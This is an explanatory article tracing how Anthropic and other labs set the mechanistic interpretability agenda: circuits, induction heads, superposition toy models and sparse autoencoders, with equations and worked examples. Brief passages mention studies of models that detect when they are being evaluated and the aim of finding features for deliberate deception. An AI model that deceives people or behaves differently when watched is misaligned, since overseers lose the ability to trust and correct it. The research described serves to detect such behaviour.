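# How AI labs set the interpretability agenda, from transformer circuits to sparse autoencoders

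## Who set the agenda, and the ideas needed to follow the dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers don't write these computations by hand. They design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and no one knows exactly how the finished network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits, separates the field from two older lines of work. One builds models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. The other explains single decisions, for instance by marking the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Mechanistic researchers want to know how a network solves a whole class of problems.

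Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had an unusually large part in interpretability research. It has published its work on its own website since December 2021, and many people outside the company took up the questions and techniques they found there. In December 2025 Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems chosen for their usefulness. A year later Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, away from a long-term effort to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers now disagree about whether the original programme was a good bet, and about how far researchers elsewhere were following the labs rather than their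 own judgement.

### The basic vocabulary

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those that earlier layers produced. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that the early work focused on, the first layers detect edges and curves, and later ones detect floppy ears or wheels.

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. A toy language model with four numbers per layer might turn the word "Barack" into (0.2, −1.3, 0, 0.7) at its second layer. In real language models, the list has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries.

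A neuron is one hidden unit of the network, and its output is a single number in an activation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. In InceptionV1, that function replaces negative values with zero. One InceptionV1 neuron outputs a large number when a curve with a radius of around 60 pixels appears at a particular angle, and a small number for a straight line.

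Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of numbers for each. Attention moves information from one token's list to another's, and the units that do this are called attention heads. If the text so far is "keep that in", an attention head can bring information from "keep" to "in" and so raise the probability that the next word is "mind". The other half of each layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and works on each token separately.

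Each token has a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that list. The running total is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets a neuron at layer 20 use what an attention head added at layer 3. An MLP neuron contributes one fixed list of numbers multiplied by the neuron's output, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

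An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its entries by 100 to 1.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in activation space, which has one axis per number. A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives how far the activation lies along the direction. For example, the activation (5, 0) lies 3 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (3, 4) lies 5 units along it. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0 for the rest.

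Researchers have a theoretical reason to prefer directions to single entries of the residual stream. One could rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour, so no single entry should mean anything in particular. In real models, some entries do behave distinctively. Anthropic's team tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights in training, in a March 2023 note on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's website for this research. Neurons are different even in theory, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. This difference matters a good deal to the people who now want to go back to reading neurons.

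A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a chosen property. For example, training on the activations for 500 French and 500 English sentences finds a direction and a threshold such that French sentences score above the threshold and English ones below it. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes pick up correlations, not causes. The French probe might actually detect accented letters, or something the model never uses.

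Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing one, to change its behaviour. If adding the French direction while a model writes English makes it switch to French, that is better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the direction affects the model's output. A direction can be found with very little data. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a study of models that detect when they are being evaluated, in which the method that worked was to subtract the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts.

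A researcher who trains a probe begins with a concept and looks for it in the network. Reverse engineering, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, starts with the network. Researchers break it into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. Most of the dispute is about how to choose the parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few of today's tools use them. Most rely on features that a second network has learned, on directions in the residual stream, or on separate models that describe activations in words.

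### From Distill to Anthropic's own website

The programme grew up around Chris Olah. According to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Olah interned at Google Brain in 2015, led OpenAI's interpretability team between 2018 and 2020, and then moved to Anthropic, where he was still interpretability research lead in June 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for opening the black box, but admits that what he himself saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his account.

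Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, published the founding text, *Zoom In*, on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions; that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously; and that analogous features and circuits form in different models. They modelled their approach on cell biology, where better microscopes had changed what scientists could study.

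The evidence was narrow but detailed. The researchers gave seven arguments that the curve neurons detect curves. For example, when they generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the neuron for the next angle began to respond. They also set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and it behaved much like the original. But another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they could find nothing these had in common. They hoped that somebody might "unfold" such a network into units with one meaning each. This became the central research problem at Anthropic, under the name "superposition".

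*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, an experimental format for which Distill invited short articles on single circuits, along with critical commentary from experts in adjacent fields. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one at a time. Anyone could suggest an article in an open Slack channel, and newcomers could ask there for a small project, but the earlier authors decided which articles to include. Just after *Zoom In* came out, Evan Hubinger wrote in a forum post of the same title that its concrete, testable claims were something "upon which you might actually be able to build a field".

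Olah left OpenAI in 2020 in a group of seven that included Amodei, and helped to found Anthropic. By August 2021 he was discussing Anthropic's research agenda in the podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The old venue, the journal Distill, had closed in the meantime. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), a notice of 2 July that Olah helped to draft, gave the reasons: volunteer editors had burnt out after spending 50 hours or more on some submissions, critics saw a kind of corruption in a journal that published its own editors, and the team had come to doubt that journal-led peer review was worthwhile. The notice recommended self-publication on standalone websites for most papers.

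Anthropic's team did this five months later, on 22 December 2021, when it published Elhage and colleagues' paper on a new site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and named the Distill series as the site's origin. The choice makes sense given the July notice. A team's own site can carry long papers with interactive diagrams, and it has no limit on scope and no queue.

It also had a drawback, which Distill's editors had raised in the same notice. They valued Distill as a place that was not "someone's home turf", and warned that outside collaborators may feel less comfortable when work appears on one organisation's blog. Their solution was a site tied to no institution. The Transformer Circuits Thread has a separate address, but its front page is headed "Anthropic's Interpretability Research", and the opening paper's 25 authors all gave Anthropic as their affiliation. Outsiders could read the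 new thread freely, but Distill had also invited them to write for the old one.

Besides papers, the team released exercises, informal video talks and a code library for interactive diagrams at launch. In May 2023 it began adding short bulletins of unfinished work, and it asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, appears in one of these bulletins. They are valuable to doctoral students elsewhere, but they also mean that outsiders see the lab's hunches months before any finished evidence, at about the time when a student is choosing what to work on.

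### What it means to set an agenda

A lab sets an agenda when its choice of what to work on, and how, shapes the choices of researchers elsewhere. The problems and methods those researchers adopt are better evidence of this than citations, since a paper can mention *Zoom In* in its opening paragraph without being influenced by it. Being first is also not enough to set an agenda.

Researchers outside a lab may adopt its problem, as when university researchers assume that neurons with several meanings are the main obstacle and set out to untangle them. They may adopt its method, which in Anthropic's case was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. They may build on its code, trained models and teaching material, which make some projects easier than others. They may also adopt its measures of success, which is the easiest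 sign of influence to overlook and perhaps the most telling. If a method is judged by whether people can name the units it finds, it can be counted as progress even if it fails at every practical task.

None of the four proves influence by itself, because people can reach the same idea independently. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite reports from 2015 of neurons with several meanings, and theoretical work from 1981 suggesting that a network's representations need not line up with single neurons. Somebody would have worked on the problem without Anthropic. The case for influence is stronger where outsiders copied something that had obvious alternatives, or changed direction after a lab did, despite having no new results of their own.

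Researchers have drawn four different lessons from the record. Under Anthropic's original programme, the way to understand a network is to decompose it into features and trace how they interact. Smith and colleagues would choose the method based on useful tasks. Critics think the field followed Anthropic too readily, before anyone had properly tested its method against simpler ones. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the network's own neurons can be read directly, without a second network to untangle them.

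These four groups overlap. Nanda co-wrote Anthropic's first transformer paper and later Google DeepMind's announcement. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the 2020 essay and now thinks he and Olah misread its best-known example.

The main events, in order:

- March 2020: Olah and colleagues publish *Zoom In* and open the Circuits thread in Distill.
- 2020: Olah leaves OpenAI.
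- April 2021: the original Circuits thread ends.
- July 2021: Distill goes on hiatus.
- December 2021: Anthropic opens the Transformer Circuits Thread with the paper by Elhage and colleagues.
- September 2022: Anthropic publishes *Toy Models of Superposition*.
- October 2023: Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity*, on a sparse autoencoder for a one-layer model.
- May 2024: Anthropic publishes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Claude 3 Sonnet.
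- January 2025: Sharkey and colleagues publish their review of the field's open problems.
- March 2025: Google DeepMind's team lowers the priority of sparse autoencoders.
- March 2025: Anthropic publishes *Circuit Tracing*.
- December 2025: Smith and colleagues announce Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn.
- October 2026: Cammarata publishes the essay on reading neurons.
- 10 November 2026: Tigges, Kowal and colleagues publish its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.
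- 23 November 2026: Shone and Dunlap, from Anthropic's fellows programme, publish their two posts on neurons.
- 3 December 2026: Lindsey announces the new priorities of Anthropic's team.

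## Anthropic's research problem: circuits and superposition

When Anthropic's team opened its own site in December 2021, it wanted to know whether an approach that had worked on parts of an image classifier would also work on language models. Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They attempted it because developers and users were still discovering new capabilities in large models, including harmful ones, years after training. People who could read a model this way might find such capabilities sooner, and perhaps anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet.

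Anthropic's team began with very small transformers, which had at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, has 96 layers. The team hoped that simple patterns found in the small models would also appear in large ones, and at least one did.

### Where an attention head attends and what it copies

A standard attention head has four matrices. It multiplies each token's residual stream by three of them to get a query, a key and a value, which are shorter lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by the fourth matrix, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

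Elhage and colleagues rewrote this in an equivalent form that would be far too slow for running a model but is easier to read. The query and key matrices only ever act together, as the product W_QᵀW_K, which they named the QK circuit. If x stands for the residual streams of all the tokens in a text, the attention pattern is

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

where softmax is the function that turns scores into positive weights with a sum of 1. The value and output matrices also act only as a product, W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds once it attends to a token. So the QK circuit settles where the head attends and the OV circuit settles what it copies, and a researcher can study one without the other.

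Because the residual stream is a running total, the output of an attention-only model is a sum over separate paths from input to prediction. A model with no layers has a single path and can at best predict the next token from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". With one layer, each head adds a path. The head attends from the current token to an earlier one and changes the probabilities for the next token, so a large table of three-token patterns describes everything the head does.

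These tables explained some odd mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit depends only on "keep" and the current word ("in" or "at"), while its OV circuit depends only on "keep" and the next word ("mind" or "bay"). Nothing in the head combines all three words, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team often found errors of this kind. That counts in favour of the method, since an explanation that accounts for specific failures is harder to find than one that fits only the successes.

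The team said it understood a one-layer model only in roughly the way one understands a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but the model contained far too much for anyone to keep in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

### Tracing an induction head

In a two-layer model, attention heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The two-layer model that the team studied most closely used this mainly to continue sequences that had already occurred in the text. The team named the heads that do this "induction heads".

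Take a text that contains the words "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again. (Real models split "Dursley" into several tokens, but the mechanism is the same.)

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at "Dursley" attends one place back, to "Mrs", and adds a trace of that word to the residual stream at "Dursley". The stream there now carries the information that the preceding word was "Mrs".
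2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current word, which is the second "Mrs". It forms its keys from the traces of preceding words. The key at "Dursley" matches, so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies what it attends to, which raises the probability that the next word is "Dursley".

Without the previous-token head, the induction head could only match the second "Mrs" to the first "Mrs", which is one place too early. The circuit therefore needs two layers, so ordinary one-layer models never form it.

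The rule doesn't depend on which words make up the pair, so it should work on nonsense too. The team tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where no knowledge of English could help, and the induction heads attended to the right places. They also checked the weights for copying. If a matrix copies, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, which means roughly that groups of tokens raise their own scores. All the induction heads scored at the extreme for both circuits, which agrees with their behaviour. A bug in the team's software had distorted a diagram, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The three steps above are therefore the minimal version of what this model does.

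### How far induction heads explain in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context to use. This improvement is one meaning of "in-context learning", and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it, even in large models. The paper measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This measure covers everything a model gains from context, so it can't isolate a particular skill, such as learning a task from a few examples.

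The team tracked 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters through training. In models with at least two layers, the advantage at the 500th token rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 natural-log units between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change.

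The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads cause the improvement, so the team ran two kinds of experiment on small models. In the first, the team altered the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it. This does the job of the previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. As predicted, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier than usual in two-layer models. In the second, the team ran trained models with one head removed at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

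The team did not run such removals on its full-scale models, where its evidence was the same abrupt change and some examples. In a 40-layer model, one head that copies random sequences also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. In a made-up sorting task with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. So induction heads can do more than literal copying, but the examples don't show how much of the models' in-context learning they account for.

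Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also gave reasons to doubt the last column. For the large models they had only about 15 snapshots of training, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. The models might also be learning something more general in that window, how to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. Those other mechanisms might matter more in a large model, which has many more heads. The team published anyway, partly because it expected indirect evidence to be common in this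 field and wanted people to report it.

The results have held up to different degrees. The split into QK and OV circuits is algebra, apart from some simplifications such as leaving out a normalisation step, so no experiment can overturn it, though people can still disagree about how much of a real model it helps to explain. The causal findings on small models also stand, and by February 2023 several groups had reproduced the general results on induction heads, while others were tracing new circuits of attention heads. The claim about large models was a hypothesis in 2022, and this evidence doesn't settle it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a second kind of induction head, which finds the right place from token positions, so observing the behaviour is not enough to identify the circuit.

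### Why polysemantic neurons blocked the programme

MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness. Their method of separate paths relies on an attention head being linear once its attention pattern is fixed, which lets a researcher multiply the matrices along a path and read the result. This doesn't work for MLP neurons, because they apply a non-linear function. The researcher instead has to do what had worked for InceptionV1 and find out what each neuron represents, then how the network computes it, and then where the network uses it.

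This requires each neuron to have only one meaning. A polysemantic neuron has several, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. If such a neuron has a strong connection to a later one, the connection may exist because of the cats or the cars, and the weight is the same in either case. The ambiguity multiplies along a circuit. If ten neurons have three meanings each, there are 59,049 ways to choose one meaning per neuron.

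Most neurons in language models seemed to be such neurons. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through a model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The team had reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons throughout the model, since MLP layers have many neurons and their non-linear function should encourage this, so some other factor had to be working against it.

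The superposition hypothesis is a possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer with two neurons stores one feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6), both neurons respond to both features. Because the directions are at right angles, two linear readouts can still recover the features exactly, and a rotation would give each feature its own axis. Under superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

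A network might well benefit from such overlap because most features are rare. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example, so a neuron reserved for him would be idle nearly all the time. Geometry also helps. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

### A network small enough to check

The idea of superposition was not entirely new. *Zoom In* had suggested it in 2020, and other researchers had earlier proposed that the vector for a word with several senses is a blend of one vector per sense. But the field had no case where anyone could be sure it was happening. Elhage, Hume and colleagues created one in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using features they had made up.

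Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ that the network gives to feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h lies along each of these directions. The list b holds an adjustable offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the loss

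L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which is the squared error of the recovered list, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance Iᵢ.

In one experiment, the network had five features of different importance and two dimensions. When all the features were nearly always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Larger versions behaved similarly. A version without the ReLU never showed superposition, however sparse the features were.

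### An example with three features

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show why sparsity matters. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, for instance (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two directions is −1/2. The offsets are zero, and each feature is either off (0) or on (1).

If only the first feature is on, h is (1, 0). Measuring along the three directions gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), which ReLU turns into the correct output, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are on, each reduces the other's reading by half. The readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If all three are on, the directions cancel and the network outputs (0, 0, 0).

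So the arrangement fails only when features collide, meaning that two or more are on at once. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is on in about 3% of inputs, and two or more are on in about 0.03%. Collisions therefore occur in about 1% of the inputs where any feature is on. If each feature is on half the time, they occur in 57% of those inputs.

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each, drop the third, and always output the third's average value. If the features are equally important and each is on 1% of the time, dropping one gives an average squared error of 0.0099 per input, about 65 times the triangle's 0.00015. If each is on half the time, the triangle's error is larger, at 0.56 compared with 0.25 for dropping a feature. The two errors are equal when each feature is on a third of the time.

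The ReLU is essential. Without it, the readings (1, −0.5, −0.5) would be wrong even with no collision. Elhage and colleagues put this in general terms by looking at inputs with a single feature on, which make up nearly all the non-empty inputs when features are very sparse. For a feature at full strength, the loss has two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from failing to represent a feature. The second is interference, the false readings that one feature causes in others. If two directions have a negative dot product, ReLU removes the false reading and the overlap adds no error. If the dot product is positive but small, a negative offset can push the reading below zero. The pentagon relies on such offsets because its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of about 0.31. The network learned slightly negative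 offsets, and slightly longer directions to compensate for the offsets.

A network can represent fewer features than the exponential number suggested by the near-right-angle argument, because several features are usually on at once and their interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements. It implies that the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though more features fit per dimension as they get rarer. If features are on 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the limit is nearly seven times higher.

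These models only store features, but the team also showed that a network can calculate with features in superposition. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The simple solution uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it can handle only 20 features. When features were often present, each neuron served one feature. As features became rarer, the network mixed several in one neuron, until every neuron was highly polysemantic. This gave useful approximations rather than exact answers.

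In between, some neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others. Such a neuron looks easy to interpret in the examples that activate it most, but is much harder to interpret at lower activations. Researchers had already seen this pattern in real language models.

### Why the team wanted a list of every feature

The team was interested in superposition mainly because of an argument about safety. It wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests can't provide this confidence, since a model that behaves well on a million prompts may still misbehave on the next. With a complete list of the model's features, researchers could make claims about all of them, and therefore about everything the model computes, including problems nobody had thought to test for. The team called this idea "enumerative safety".

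A model with knowledge of the world needs to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a novel, so researchers shouldn't expect to find no feature for it. Elhage and colleagues instead suggested claiming that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits.

In a network without superposition, each feature has its own neuron, so researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. With superposition, nobody knows which directions represent features or how many there are. Superposition also makes simpler safety checks less reliable. For example, a check might compare a new activation with activations from known examples of deception and raise an alarm if they point in similar directions, but activations can also point in similar directions because unrelated features overlap. Anthropic's team therefore defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that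 lets researchers enumerate all the features.

Olah repeated the link to safety in a 2023 essay, *Interpretability Dreams*, which presented superposition as the problem the team had to solve before it could build what it ultimately cared about. This order of work made sense on the team's own premises. If weights make sense only between units that each have one meaning, and safety claims have to cover the whole model, then superposition makes it hard both to interpret the weights and to support those claims.

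The argument sets a high standard for any solution, because a claim about all features fails if the list is incomplete, and the missing features might be the rare ones that matter. A partial list could still help researchers find problems, but that is a weaker reason for making one. The team had noticed that features which tend to occur together often get directions nearly at right angles, so a researcher who looked only at a narrow range of inputs could treat superposition as absent. It judged that this wasn't enough for safety, where an explanation has to hold on every input.

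### How it became a shared problem

Before 2022, an outsider who wanted to help with polysemantic neurons had a puzzling observation to start from and not much else. *Toy Models* supplied a definition, a network small enough to train on a laptop, a notebook of code and a list of open questions. It also named three ways to a solution:

- **Train models without superposition.** In the toy models a penalty on activations is enough, but the team expected a large loss of performance in real ones. It thought that mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each token, might reduce the cost.
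- **Find the features afterwards.** One takes a finished model and searches for a larger set of directions that describes its activations with only a few active at a time. This leaves the model's performance alone, but the search is enormous. For a large language model, the team imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens.
- **Combine the two.** One might train a model with less superposition and then search it.

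The team also invited several outside researchers, with whom it had discussed early results, to comment on the paper. Many of them, including people at DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research, repeated the experiments with their own code. The two OpenAI researchers reported that this was surprisingly easy. The basic model is simple enough that a post on the forum LessWrong, *toy models of superposition simplified by hand*, works through a case with three features.

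Some commenters went further. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly. He found an arrangement missing from the original paper, in which two important and frequent features share nearly the same direction. Redwood's group found that the conditions for superposition look quite different when another activation function replaces ReLU. This matters for generalising the results, since language models use various activation functions. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer, who had co-written the original paper, trained toy models in which each neuron had one meaning, in some cases with no apparent loss of performance. Three researchers at the company Conjecture began work on the second of the three routes, using a sparse autoencoder.

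This is good evidence that the basic results are correct. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the team chose whom to invite and a toy model takes little time to reproduce. Still, independent researchers and researchers at competing labs were working on the same problem in the same terms within weeks or months of Anthropic stating it.

### What the toy model takes for granted

The experiments prove that a small network will use superposition under certain conditions, but not that real networks meet those conditions. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

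The most basic premise is that a network has a definite list of features. The toy model has one because the researchers wrote it. For real networks, the team couldn't settle on a definition of a feature. It considered counting any function of the input, which seemed too broad, and counting only properties that humans understand, which would rule out anything new that a model discovers. It worked with a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The definition also assumes that polysemantic neurons would separate in a large enough network, which nobody had shown.

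The toy model also assumes that features are directions. Models trained on moves in the board game Othello provided some independent support for this. Researchers had found that a non-linear probe could recover the state of the board from such a model's activations but a linear one couldn't, which counted against the idea. Olah argued that the model might be using different features from the ones the probes were trained to detect. Neel Nanda then found that a linear probe works if it is trained to detect "my colour" and "the opponent's colour" instead of black and white. Changing the activations along these directions also changed the model's moves to suit the altered board. The idea passed a test it could have failed, but the test used one small model of a simple game and shows only that some features are directions.

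The toy features are also rare and outnumber the dimensions, and in most of the experiments they occur independently. The first two properties seem plausible for language, though the team could not measure either in a real model. Features in language are clearly not independent, and when the team made the toy features occur together, their arrangement changed. If two features were strongly correlated and space was short, the network sometimes stored a blend of the two and lost the difference between them, so no method could recover the original pair from the activations.

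The task is also artificial. Most of the toy networks had to reproduce their whole input, so every feature they could represent reduced their error. A language model has to predict the next token and can discard whatever doesn't help with that.

The team connected the toy model to real networks by pointing to observations it would explain. Real networks often have neurons with one clear meaning and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features should be more specific and so rarer. The first MLP layer of a language model is extremely polysemantic, perhaps because its neurons separate rare cases such as "die" in English and "die" in German. Researchers had made these observations before anyone built the toy model, so they support it less strongly than a successful prediction would. There were also other explanations. Researchers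 at Conjecture, for example, proposed describing activations by regions of the space, and in 2026 Cammarata went further and denied that neurons need untangling.

In 2022 there was no direct way to decide. The team could check the toy networks because it knew their true features, but nobody knew the true features of a real model.

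## Anthropic's method: sparse autoencoders from a one-layer model to Claude

Anthropic's team tried all three approaches to superposition that *Toy Models* had proposed. The first was to train models without it, and the researchers would have been glad to study such a model even if it was too weak for practical use. But when they trained language models with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons were still polysemantic.

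*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains this result with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier trained toy networks with one feature per neuron and no apparent increase in loss, but those networks minimised squared error rather than the cross-entropy loss used to train language models.

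So the team turned to searching models that were already trained. This is a case of dictionary learning, an established problem where the goal is to find a large set of directions (the dictionary) such that each data point is a sum of only a few of them. The researchers worried that the strongest methods might find structure that the network itself can't access, because solving the problem exactly is intractable in general and a network certainly doesn't do it. They preferred the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is about as powerful as one MLP layer and takes little enough compute to run on billions of activations.

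Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic credit Lee Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while their own team was still exploring them as one approach among several. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues started from the same problem of polysemantic neurons in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), and they published interim reports on a six-layer model before Anthropic's paper came out. Researchers outside Anthropic therefore had an equal part in finding the method that Anthropic later made famous.

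### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy its input by way of a middle layer. It works as follows:

1. **Collect activations.** Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation at one chosen place for each token.
2. **Encode.** The SAE multiplies each activation by a matrix to get one reading per latent. There are usually many more latents than numbers in the activation.
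3. **Keep few active.** ReLU sets negative readings to zero, and training pushes most of the others below zero too.
4. **Rebuild.** Each latent has its own direction. The SAE multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results.
5. **Train.** An optimiser adjusts the SAE's weights to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original while keeping the latents small. The language model doesn't change.

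If h is the activation and z is the list of latent values, the encoder is

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

and the decoder is

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Row i of Wₑ contains the weights with which latent i reads the activation, and column i of W_d is the direction that latent i writes. The list b_d is a fixed starting point, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The list bₑ sets a threshold for each latent. Training minimises the average over all recorded activations of

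L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the copy. Without it, the SAE could minimize the loss by switching off every latent. The second term is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty. Without it, the SAE could spread each activation over any number of latents, and nothing in the loss would favor latents that match something a person could name. Researchers have to choose the number λ, which sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for smaller latent values.

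Nobody labels the data at any point. Researchers find out what a latent responds to only afterwards, by reading the texts that activate it.

### Recovering one of three features

The triangle example in the previous section had three features in two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a researcher records this network's activations without knowing the directions. If each feature is on 1% of the time, most of the records are (0, 0). About 99% of the rest equal one of the three directions, and the other 1% are sums of two or three.

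An SAE with three latents can use the three directions as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns, with all offsets at zero. For the activation (1, 0), only the first latent is active after ReLU, with a value of 1, and the decoder returns the original activation, 1 × (1, 0). This latent has recovered the first feature, because it is active when that feature is on and inactive when either of the other features is on alone.

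A low squared error is not enough to find this solution. An SAE with four latents, for right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1), could rebuild every activation perfectly, even the sums. But the second feature would activate "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, and the third feature would also activate "left", making that latent polysemantic.

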